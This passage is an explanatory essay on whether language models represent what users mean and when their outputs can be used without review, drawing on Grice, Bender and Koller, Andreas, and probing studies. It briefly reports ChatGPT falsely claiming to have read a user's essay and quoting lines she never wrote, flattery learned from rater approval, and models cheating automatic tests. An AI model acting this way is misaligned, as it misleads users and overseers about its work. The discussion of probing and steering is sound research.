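# Do language models represent what users mean, and when can their outputs be used without review?

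## What do "user intent", "representation" and "unchecked reliance" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. People use these models to answer questions, write software, draft contracts and, increasingly, carry out whole jobs on a computer. Anyone who gives a model such a job has to ask whether it tracks what they want or only produces the kind of text that usually follows such a request. They also have to ask when they are justified in acting on the result without anyone checking it.

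Whether a model's outputs can be used without review seems to depend on whether the model represents what the user means, because relying on a system that doesn't understand the request sounds reckless. That dependence is hard to judge until the key terms are defined more precisely. "What the user wants" covers several different things, engineers and philosophers use "represent" in different senses, and people often write "trust" when they mean "reliance".

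### How a language model works

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* gives the example of "undesired", which some models split into "und", "es" and "ired". The model computes a probability for every token that could come next in the sequence. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer comes out one token at a time.

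A language model first uses a table to turn each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then modifies. In each layer, components called attention heads let the lists at different positions influence one another, and another network transforms each list separately. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. By Ruyant's figures, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about a hundred layers and more than ten thousand numbers in each hidden state; later models differ. The word "old" enters the first layer as the same list in every text, but some layers later the list at its position also reflects the words that came before it. If a model represents what a user means, the hidden states are the place to look for that representation.

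These numbers result from training rather than being written by hand. In the first stage, next-token prediction, an algorithm runs the model on a huge collection of texts, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and slightly adjusts billions of internal settings to make that token more probable. A model with only this training continues text. Given "Delete the old backups to free up space", it might well continue with "Empty the recycle bin", since such sentences appear together in lists of computer tips.

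Developers therefore train the model further. One kind of training teaches it to follow an instruction instead of continuing the instruction's text. In preference training, people rate a model's outputs, and developers use the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate any given text. The developers then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. This directly rewards high ratings, but a rater can like an answer that would have failed the user.

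An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, and surrounding software runs it (searching a disk, sending an email, deleting a file) and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there, perhaps for hundreds of steps. A person usually decides whether to act on a chatbot's answer, but an agent's commands may run without anyone reviewing them first.

### Three layers of intent

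Take an agent with access to a company's server, and a user who types: "Delete the old backups to free up space."

The literal instruction is what these words mean by themselves, which is to remove old backups to free disk space. It doesn't specify how old a backup must be to count as old.

A user's communicative intent is what she meant the model to understand from her words. Suppose that by "old" she meant the nightly copies from before March, when the company changed its backup system. An agent that deletes everything more than a week old follows one ordinary reading of "old" but goes against what she meant.

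Her underlying goal is the result she wants, which here is to free up space without losing anything the company needs. Suppose she has forgotten that one copy from February holds the only surviving version of last year's accounts. Deleting that copy would fit both her words and what she meant by them, but it would defeat her goal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) credits the philosopher with the first philosophical analysis of the difference between what speakers say and what they mean. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagines someone asking how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank. The reply is that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. With the last remark, the speaker says only that the friend has not been to prison, but may mean that he is the sort of person to give in to temptation. Grice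 calls a meaning conveyed indirectly like this an implicature.

On Grice's account, listeners work out what a speaker meant by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, so that the remark is informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear for the purpose at hand. In the backup request, the user added "to free up space", which is relevant only if it bears on what to delete. If some of the old copies are on an external drive with plenty of room, deleting them won't help with the shortage, so she presumably means the ones on the full disk. She could cancel that inference without contradicting herself by adding "and clear the external drive too". Grice took the fact that an inference can be cancelled this way as a mark of implicature.

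Even literal meaning requires some context. Grice points out that someone who knows English but not the context can only partly understand "He is in the grip of a vice", because they don't know who "he" is, when the sentence was spoken, or whether "vice" means a bad habit or a workshop tool. So the agent must work out which server and which backups the instruction refers to before it can understand even its literal meaning.

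The line between communicative intent and the underlying goal is less obvious, but Grice's theory of meaning helps to draw it. When a driver flashes her headlights at an oncoming car at night, she intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because he recognises her intention. Philosophers have since revised the details, but on any version close to this one, a requirement that the user has never thought of cannot be part of what she meant, because she had no intention about it for anyone to recognise. The forgotten accounts therefore belong only to the underlying goal, and an agent could interpret her message perfectly and still destroy them.

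Grice also noticed that people cooperating in a conversation may share only an immediate aim. Two people mending a car both want it to run, but each may be planning to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. Someone can therefore understand the shared aim of an exchange without knowing what either party ultimately wants.

### Three tests for representation

Machine-learning engineers often call any hidden state a "representation", whatever it does. In that sense, every model represents something about every request, so it is not worth asking whether models represent user intent. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, and other philosophers object to this usage for that reason.

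*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives a stricter sense of "representation". It takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and explains how to test a language model against them. Harding divides the model at some layer. The lower part turns an input *s* into a hidden state *h(s)*, and the upper part turns *h(s)* into an output. *Z* is some property of the input, which for the backup request could be whether the user means to include the external drive.

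Harding calls the first criterion Information. Across many inputs, the hidden states must carry information about *Z*, in the sense of the formula

*I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)*

where *H(Z)* is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the hidden state and *H(Z | h)* is the uncertainty left afterwards. If half of all users mean to include the drive, the uncertainty at the start is 1 bit. If the hidden state always allows a verdict that is right 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, and the state carries about 0.53 bits. In practice researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the property from hidden states, and see how it does on inputs it has not met before.

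A hidden state can carry information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Similarly, as Yetman remarks, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it, but drivers don't use that information to navigate. Harding's next criterion, Use, therefore requires the system to use the information when it performs its task. To test this, researchers alter the hidden state so that it carries less information about *Z* but is otherwise unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse. Keeping everything else unchanged is hard because the same few thousand numbers carry information about many properties at once, and removing information about one can easily disturb another.

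The last criterion, Misrepresentation, is that the state can be wrong. Harding counts a hidden state as incorrect when it leads the later layers to treat the input as having a property that it lacks. In one of her invented examples, a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its hidden state represents "waltzes" as a verb. The possibility of error separates a representation from a mere trace. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) defines information as whatever someone can learn from a thing's causal history, as when someone learns of a fire from its smoke. Information in this sense is always true, whereas a representation may be false.

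It is hard to say what makes a state wrong. Suppose a hidden state usually occurs when users mean "from before March", but occasionally occurs when they mean "everything but the latest copy". We could say that it represents the first meaning and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "either the first or the second" and is never wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces this disjunction problem to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and argues that every theory of representation has to face it. Part of the paper's answer is to look at the parts of the system that use the state. If later layers use it to delete only what dates from before March, then the state represents "from before March", and its occurrences in the other cases are errors.

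Yetman keeps criteria close to Information and Use but drops Misrepresentation. Harding wants incorrect representations to explain failures, and Yetman replies that correct representations do not always lead to success, nor incorrect ones to failure. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways does fine with a map that has only the highways right. This is a fair point about explanation, but it does not count against the criterion, which requires only that error be possible, and Yetman's second map is wrong about most of the city. Harding also accepts that incorrect states do not always harm performance. The criterion seems worth keeping for a question about user intent, because a state is about the user only if it could be wrong about the user.

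A model represents something if its hidden states carry information about it, the model's output depends on that information, and the model can be wrong about it. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. Meeting them does not show that a model has beliefs or understands anything in a richer sense.

Good answers alone are not enough to pass these tests, because any finite set of inputs and good outputs could come from a look-up table, which stores each answer next to its question and computes nothing. Yetman describes such tables as unable to go beyond what someone put into them. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 gives perfect answers within that range but has no answer to 13 × 12.

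An agent can do what a user wants without representing her intent. For example, an agent that always takes "old" to mean "more than thirty days" does exactly what a user wants when she happens to mean thirty days, but it would have done the same had she meant ninety. To distinguish this agent from one that tracks her meaning, researchers have to vary what the user means, for instance by changing the earlier conversation, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Success on unfamiliar cases makes a plain look-up table implausible, but Yetman warns that it does not by itself establish representation. This is why researchers also look inside models, using probes and steering, which means changing hidden states while the model runs. Whether predicting text could ever give rise to states that track a writer's meaning is a separate dispute.

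### Reliance, trust and warrant

To rely on an output is to act on it, for example by running the code, sending the letter or letting the deletion go ahead. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with autopilots and other automatic systems, defines trust roughly as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because switching it on is more trouble than it saves. People may also rely on an output without fully trusting it, as when someone with a deadline runs code that she has doubts about.

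People sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. Lee and See use the established terms for these failures, misuse and disuse respectively. When an automatic navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

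Many philosophers define trust more narrowly than Lee and See do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes Annette Baier's view that a person whose trust fails can feel betrayed, while a person who merely relied on something, such as an alarm clock, can only be disappointed. We can leave open whether people can trust a language model in this sense, because acting on its output is reliance either way.

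Unchecked reliance means acting on an output that no person has reviewed, even if automatic checks have run. For example, a script may block the deletion of any file that has no second copy. If an agent then deletes forty backups without anyone reading the list, the reliance is unchecked, though far from careless. An output can also be wrong after a person has reviewed it. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of court rules on AI in New York, separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling case that the draft never mentions. A reader can check a citation against the record, but has to redo the research to find a missing case because nothing in the draft points to it.

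Reliance is warranted when the evidence available at the time justifies it. This differs from "appropriate reliance" in human–computer interaction research, which Williams explains as relying on a tool when it is right and not when it is wrong. Researchers can use that standard to score people after an experiment, but users can't apply it when deciding whether to rely on a tool, because they don't yet know whether it is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes trust that is justified, for example by good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded because the other party really is trustworthy, so trust can be justified even when the other party is untrustworthy.

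So a warranted act can turn out badly. Suppose an agent has handled 20,000 requests like the backup request on similar servers and has removed something needed in four of them, and the server keeps deleted files for thirty days. The user is plausibly warranted in letting the agent run without reading its list. If the agent deletes the accounts and nobody notices until day thirty-one, she has been unlucky, but her evidence was good. A colleague who runs an untested agent on the only copies of his files, with no way to restore them, acts without warrant even if every deletion is harmless.

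The count of four depends on which layer of intent whoever counted had in mind. An agent may follow the literal instruction in all 20,000 cases and fail the underlying goal in hundreds. Here "error rate" means the share of outputs on a stated kind of task that fail to give the user what they wanted. Anyone who quotes an error rate therefore has to say which layer of intent they measured.

People find it hard to separate warrant from outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five studies in which students read about medical decisions and money gambles, along with how each had turned out. The students rated the thinking as better when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. The same bias could make an agent's user look foolish after one bad deletion, or her careless colleague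 look shrewd after a good result. The loss of the accounts is still evidence for the next decision, because it is a fifth failure in 20,001 requests.

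## Can a system trained to predict text track what a writer means?

During training on next-token prediction, a model receives only the text people wrote. If "Delete the old backups to free up space" appears in that text, the model receives the words but not the server, the backups or anything the writer had in mind. Some linguists and philosophers conclude that no amount of such training could teach a model to identify a writer's communicative intent. Others answer that the intent helped cause the words, so inferring it helps predict them.

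### The argument that text is not enough

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, start from a definition of meaning. They use "form" for whatever is observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a file. Meaning is then a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that someone can use it to convey. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*. Their argument has three premises:

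- Meaning links expressions to communicative intents, which are about things outside language.
- A language model receives only form in training.
- Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to recover the link.

The argument depends mainly on the last premise, about form, which Bender and Koller support with a thought experiment. The premise about meaning is a definition, and they use "language model" to mean a system whose only training task is to predict strings.

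In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself, and it manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it sends "Cool idea, great job!" because B often answered similar messages that way, and A may well be satisfied. When a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks, and she begs for a way to defend herself, the octopus can't help her. Bender and Koller gave a similar message to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which continued it with "You're not going to get away with this!"

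A current chatbot would do better with the bear, but developers now train leading models on images, human ratings and the results of running code as well as on text, so its success wouldn't refute the argument. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could pick up meaning from form combined with other kinds of data. They even grant that a suitably equipped learner might partly learn what Java code does from a large collection of Java programs, because the collection includes unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should give for a certain input. Their conclusion therefore applies to the first stage of training, not to the finished product.

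Even for that stage, the premise about form looks too strong. Bender and Koller think it hopeless to reconstruct intents without a way to form and test hypotheses about them, but the octopus has one. If it guesses that A is running out of food, it can predict what she will write tomorrow and check the prediction against her message. They also argue that people keep forming new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. It would not have to if it learned a general idea of what people on islands want and how they ask for it, because that would carry over to new messages. The octopus cannot, however, test for a difference that never shows up in any message.

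Which physical objects the word "coconut" picks out may be a difference of that kind. Whether this leaves the octopus without meaning depends on where words get their content. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the thought experiment is strongest if content comes only from causal or informational contact with the world. A rival view is that internal states can represent things by being related to each other in the same pattern as those things, like points on a map. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers some support: word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use for words, can be mapped onto the embeddings of vision models accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts. Text must therefore carry much of the world's structure, although the mapping also needed a vision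 model. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), the answer depends on what meaning is. If meaning is reference, the octopus lacks it, but language models may well capture what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way an expression presents its object.

Much of this matters less for user intent than it first seems. Someone who asks for "a look at" an essay may want proofreading or a critique, and a system can tell those wishes apart without having seen an essay. The octopus could presumably learn from the messages on the cable alone to tell whether A wants advice or only sympathy.

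### Parrots and sequence predictors

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) extend the argument to the text that models produce. They describe a language model as a stochastic parrot that stitches together pieces of language according to statistics about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". Its text has no communicative intent behind it and isn't based on a model of the reader's state of mind. People find the text coherent because they build a picture of the author of anything they read, even when there is no author. The paper gives the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" and they took the fluent output for what he meant.

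The example is a good reason to be careful with fluent text. But a system with no intentions of its own could still carry information about someone else's, and that information is all a user needs when she asks whether a model has followed her request. The paper's main argument against this possibility is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, which repeats the premise about form.

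"Stochastic parrot" now refers to several claims, and *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates seven of them. The post rejects the claim that models merely record which words tend to follow which, though that was a fair description of language models in 2010. It does not reject the claim that a model cannot be held accountable for what it writes. Accountability is a social position, so a model could lack it and still represent a request well, even though Bender, Gebru and colleagues proposed it as a way to recognise communicative intent. According to *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), the comparison also fails because reasoning models, unlike parrots, gain information from their own words when they write out intermediate steps before answering.

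Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, is more concerned with how people describe these systems. According to Shanahan, someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text, though they seem to be asking about the Moon. He imagines a simple question-answering program, BOT, which gives Alice the correct answer that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A person who gave her this answer would be trying to inform her, based on what she wants to know. BOT has no communicative intent and, on Shanahan's account, does not know that a person is asking.

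Shanahan's argument depends on treating "predicts the next words" as a full description of what the model does. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) objects that one could just as well stop at calling the model a number cruncher. People prefer "next token predictor" because it explains more, and for the same reason they should also describe what the model has learned in order to predict. Shanahan would probably accept much of this. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he regrets the sentences that made him sound as if a chatbot were *just* a predictor. He says that his subject was the proper use of words like "belief", and that these words need fewer caveats as systems gain vision, tools and bodies. Neither paper rules out that a predictor's hidden states could carry information about what a writer wants.

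*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) is the newest full statement of the sceptical case, and it is about the model's own words. Its example is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. When a person says this, the speaker's intention settles who is meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has no such intention, so nothing settles who is meant when it produces the same sentences, and that the point extends to all language. Stone and Stojnić (2026) reply in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that the conventions of English give the output its meaning, whether or not the system has a mind. The dispute matters less in practice than it sounds, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that users can get true beliefs and even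 knowledge from text they call meaningless. However, they also deny that models can interpret other people's intentions, citing Bender and Koller.

### What accurate prediction rewards

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a good text predictor will sometimes infer partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these will shape its output much as the writer's real intentions shaped the text. People with various beliefs and desires write because they intend to communicate something, but a model is trained only on the text they produce. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so to continue it plausibly a model must estimate what else someone who does believe it would say.

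The reasoning has a simple mathematical form. Let *c* be the context so far, *w* a possible continuation and *i* a possible intent. Then

*P(w | c) = Σᵢ P(i | c) × P(w | i, c)*

The probability of a continuation is a sum over the writer's possible intents. Each term is the probability of that intent given the context, multiplied by the probability of the continuation if that was the intent.

Take a user who asks someone to look at her essay and adds that it is due tonight. She wants either proofreading or a deep critique, and before she mentions the deadline the two are equally likely. Say that people who want proofreading add such a phrase with probability 0.6, and people who want a critique with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule then gives

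*P(proofreading | "due tonight") = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75*

Now suppose that friends who know what she is after write the replies in the training text. They send a reply that only fixes typos with probability 0.8 if she wants proofreading and 0.1 if she wants a critique. The overall probability of such a reply is

*P(only typos fixed | "due tonight") = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625*

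A predictor that did not use the deadline would have put this at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Next-token prediction penalises a model more when it gave a lower probability to the text that came next, and using 0.45 where 0.625 is correct adds about 0.09 bits per request to the average penalty. That is small, but it adds up over the enormous number of texts in training, and a model can avoid it by using what the deadline suggests about the writer.

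The example depends on the friends knowing what she wants. If the people replying had only her message, their replies would depend on their guesses about what she wanted, and a model would learn to predict those guesses. It would get closer to her actual wishes only where the text includes more evidence of them, such as when she writes back, "Thanks, but I was hoping for comments on the argument."

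A reply can be a likely continuation because it fits what the writer probably meant. A model can therefore track intent even if it only predicts text, and the claim that it only predicts text doesn't refute the claim that it tracks intent without further argument.

However, the formula does not show that any actual model makes the inference. It is a theorem of probability, so it holds regardless of how the predictor works. A model could arrive at 0.625 by storing the fact that light edits often follow the words "due tonight", without any internal state that represents what the writer wants.

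To see whether prediction alone can produce such a state, Andreas built a toy encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 articles, with no information about the authors or their types. A probe identified the author's type 98% of the time from the network's hidden state at the fifth token of an unseen article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type articles 89% of the time.

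The hidden state therefore carried information about the author and influenced the output, as the criteria of Information and Use require. This shows that a system trained to predict text can represent its author, at least in a world with three kinds of author who only list their beliefs. The network as a whole has no coherent view of that world. In real models, Andreas finds only "narrow slices" of belief, desire and intention that serve particular tasks.

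One of his examples uses a real model and a test made up of questions that the internet usually answers wrongly. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered about 38% of them truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought about them carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions. The model's answers evidently depended on what sort of author the context implied, although even the professor's were wrong 42% of the time. This behaviour doesn't settle what goes on inside a model. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, provides newer and more direct evidence by reading one kind of communicative intent from the hidden states of six language models, some of which do not act on it by default.

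The sum over intents also shows that no predictor can recover an intent that leaves no trace in the context. If people who want proofreading and people who want a critique mention deadlines equally often, the probability of proofreading stays at 0.5 after "due tonight", however large the model is and however long it is trained. This limit especially affects the underlying goal. The user who has forgotten about last year's accounts writes the same message as a user whose old backups hold nothing she needs. An agent might find the accounts by searching the disk, but the disk's contents would then be part of its context.

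### Approval as a stand-in for intent

Even a perfect predictor would not always serve its user well. In the essay example, a model that draws its reply at random from the probabilities fixes only typos 62.5% of the time, whatever this particular user wants. If its other replies are all critiques, it gives her the right kind of help about 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.625 + 0.25 × 0.375). Always proofreading would be right 75% of the time.

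Preference training can close that gap because it trains the model to generate likely text of the kind that raters would approve of. Shanahan gives the example of an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom half the country loves and half hates. Asked to continue "Boris Frump is a", a model trained only on next-token prediction might be equally likely to produce a compliment or an obscenity. If developers then train it on the ratings of people told to favour neutral answers, it produces something like "a well-known politician". In the essay example, if raters scored each reply by how well it suited what the user probably wanted, proofreading would average 0.75 and a critique 0.25, and the model would learn to proofread almost every time.

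The octopus argument also doesn't cover a model trained on ratings, because ratings add information about the text that the text itself doesn't contain. Bender and Koller accept that a learner can get meaning from such additions to the extent that the data represent the communicative intent. How well do ratings represent that intent?

Human ratings don't measure what a user means very directly. The rater is often a paid stranger who knows only what the user's message reveals, so the rating reflects the rater's guess at her intent. Raters also can't reward what they don't notice. Training raises *r(c, w)*, the approval that a reply *w* gets in context *c*, which may therefore differ from the reply's usefulness to the user. Stone and Stojnić trace chatbots' flattery to this difference, arguing that raters without expertise often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a user's mistake to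 one that disappoints her. Developers also use automatic tests as rewards, but these are indirect measures too, and models sometimes pass them by cheating.

Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation with ChatGPT that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked it to help her choose which of her essays to mention in a letter to a literary agent, and she sent a link to one of them. ChatGPT had not retrieved the essay, but its reply called the essay "a stunning piece" and praised its emotional clarity. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it answered that it had read every word and quoted lines she had never written. She clearly meant to ask for a judgement based on the essays, but a rater who did not open the link could easily have approved of the first reply.

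When users rate the answers themselves, no stranger has to guess what they meant, but users can still rate an answer before they see its consequences. For example, a user whose agent has just deleted the old backups sees plenty of free space and gives the agent a high rating, weeks before anyone looks for last year's accounts and finds them gone.

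## Can a user's intent be read from a model's internal states, and does it shape the answer?

Andreas's toy network represented an article's author, but it had only three kinds of author to distinguish. Researchers test whether a full-size language model represents anything similar about its user by examining its hidden states, mainly with probes and steering. They started with easily labeled facts about users, such as age, and have only recently turned to what users want.

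### Training a probe

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a "user model" inside Llama-2-Chat-13B, a downloadable chatbot from Meta. They wanted to show users what the chatbot had inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

To train a probe they needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. Real ones were scarce, so they had two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, play users of a given kind, which produced a few thousand conversations for each attribute. They then ran Llama-2-Chat on every conversation and recorded the hidden state *h* at one layer and one position in the text. For an attribute with two values, a linear probe computes

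*p = σ(w · h + b)*

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b*, and leaves the language model alone, until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples by accident, so only its score on new conversations counts.

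Chen and colleagues trained probes at two positions. For the "reading" probes, they added a prompt that asked about the user and recorded the hidden state after it. These probes were 94% to 98% accurate on new conversations, depending on the attribute. The "control" probes, which they later used for steering, took the hidden state at the end of the user's own message and were 91% to 96% accurate. Accuracy was lower with real people, whose attributes were inferred correctly 78% of the time after six turns of conversation.

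### When the wording gives the answer away

Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, asked in a talk whether such a probe had found "a world model or a word model". Given the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the socioeconomic probe predicts a wealthy user. The model may have inferred that the speaker is wealthy, or its hidden state may carry a trace of the word "Rolls-Royce", which is like words the wealthy characters used in the training conversations. The forum post *What gives you away* reports that a small change in style, adding emoji to a message, also shifts the output of gender probes in four open models.

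A probe can't recover more information about the user than the text contains, because the model computes its hidden states from the text. But the model can combine scattered hints with its general knowledge into a form that a simple classifier can detect. It is therefore useful to compare the probe with a simple classifier given only the words.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this comparison into a formula. Let *T* be the property of interest, *I* the full input and *O* a simple description of the input, such as how often each word occurs. The floor is the share of the variation in *T* that *O* can predict:

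*floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)*

*Var(T)* is the variation in the property across all inputs, and *E[Var(T | O)]* is the average variation that remains for someone who knows *O*. Putting *I* in place of *O* gives the ceiling, the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The distance between floor and ceiling is the headroom. A probe with score *R* recovers this share of it:

*U = (R − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

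For categorical properties, Garg uses accuracy instead of shares of variation. He sets the ceiling to 1 because its true value is usually unknown for published probes of language models.

To find the floor for the user attributes, Garg took the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released and trained an ordinary classifier on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. No language model was involved. The classifier did about as well as the probes:

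| Attribute | Guessing the commonest value | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The reading probe for gender has an accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the classifier based on wording. That closes about a quarter of the gap between the classifier and perfect accuracy, but the gap is very small, and two more errors per hundred conversations would erase the gain. Every control probe scores below the classifier. Garg also trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat. Its accuracy dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90, so it had partly learned the habits of the chatbot playing the user.

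Garg concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish that the language model has a user model, but adds that this doesn't show it lacks one. The chatbots wrote their lines to reveal the attribute, so the probes could hardly do better than a word count. A fair test needs conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

Some other well-known probes do better under the same analysis. Othello-GPT is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. A classifier that knows who placed each disc, but not which discs have since flipped, can tell the state of a square 81% of the time. A linear probe of the model's internal states gets 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. Probes for whether a statement is true also did well when researchers trained them on comparisons of numbers and tested them on Spanish–English translations.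 They were right 97% of the time, while a baseline that used only word counts was right 49% of the time. In both cases the model must have done something that the baselines could not.

Low scores need the same care, because the ceiling can fall. In one of Garg's experiments with small models, noisier data lowered a probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still recovered about four fifths of the headroom. For user intent, the ceiling depends on how much of the intent can be inferred from the text. Nothing in the backup request points to the forgotten accounts, so a probe's failure to find this part of the user's underlying goal is not evidence of a flaw in the model.

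### The same last message with different intents

Age and income may bear on what a user wants, but Kwon tests a communicative intent directly, with a design that largely answers the objection about wording. In each of 120 messages, someone shares something they have made. Half of the senders want recognition and half want an honest evaluation. Both versions end in exactly the same words, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." They differ only in an earlier clause, where the sender either expresses pride in the birdhouse or asks for blunt criticism. The probe uses the hidden state at the end, just before the model would start its reply.

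Even when prompts end identically, attention heads could carry forward a trace of an earlier word like "blunt". Kwon therefore wrote eight wordings of each clause, trained the probe on seven pairs and tested it on the eighth, leaving out each pair in turn. A classifier that counted words scored 0.48 on the unfamiliar wordings, no better than guessing. The probe scored 1.00 in Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and in five other models of up to 14 billion parameters from four model families.

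The probe's accuracy in the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 0.74 at layer 6 to 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. Kwon also ran a deliberately flawed version of the test, in which the wording gave the label away, and the probe scored 1.00 from layer 6 onwards. The slower rise in the proper test suggests that the model computes the intent over several layers.

Kwon then probed two models that had been trained only to predict the next token, and not yet to follow instructions or please raters. The probe scored 0.99 on both. We would expect this result if Andreas's argument is right, and it counts against the idea that models learn about a sender's intent only from human ratings.

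Word counting is a weak baseline, however. A classifier that treated "flaws" and "weak points" as related would probably do better on unfamiliar phrasings, and Garg says a stronger classifier could raise his own floors. Another of Kwon's tests makes it less likely that the probe merely detects a mention of criticism. In that test, both kinds of sender make an explicit request, and some of those who want recognition mention feedback only to decline it. The probe still scored 0.90 to 1.00 in four models, against 0.69 for word counts.

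In all these messages the sender more or less states what she wants. Unstated wishes are harder for a model to infer, and the results are weaker. Kwon had senders say, for example, that the object was a birthday present for their mother, which suggests a wish for appreciation, or that it was going into a portfolio, which suggests a wish for scrutiny. Probes scored 0.87 to 0.95 across the six models, compared with 0.65 for word counts. By Garg's formula, the probes closed 63% to 86% of the gap between the word-count score and a perfect score of 1.

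Birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, so a probe might be detecting warmth instead of intent. When Kwon trained the probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, it scored between 0.63 and 0.83, which is better than guessing but far from perfect. Kwon also tested messages in which a person describes a difficulty and only the context suggests whether they want support or help solving it. Probes scored 0.71 to 0.86 on these, compared with 0.57 for word counts, closing roughly one third to two thirds of the gap between the word-count score and a perfect score.

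These models convincingly meet Harding's criterion of Information when the sender states an intent, and to a lesser degree when the model has to infer it. But only a few intents were tested, each a choice between two options, whereas a request to reorganise a company's backups could have dozens of reasonable readings.

### Does the reply depend on the intent?

To find out whether a model uses the information it carries, researchers often steer it. Kwon takes the direction that separates the two intents, according to a probe, and adds it to the hidden state while the model writes:

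*h′ = h + c · m · v*

Here *v* is the direction with its length set to 1, *m* is the average size of the hidden states at that layer, and *c* is the dose.

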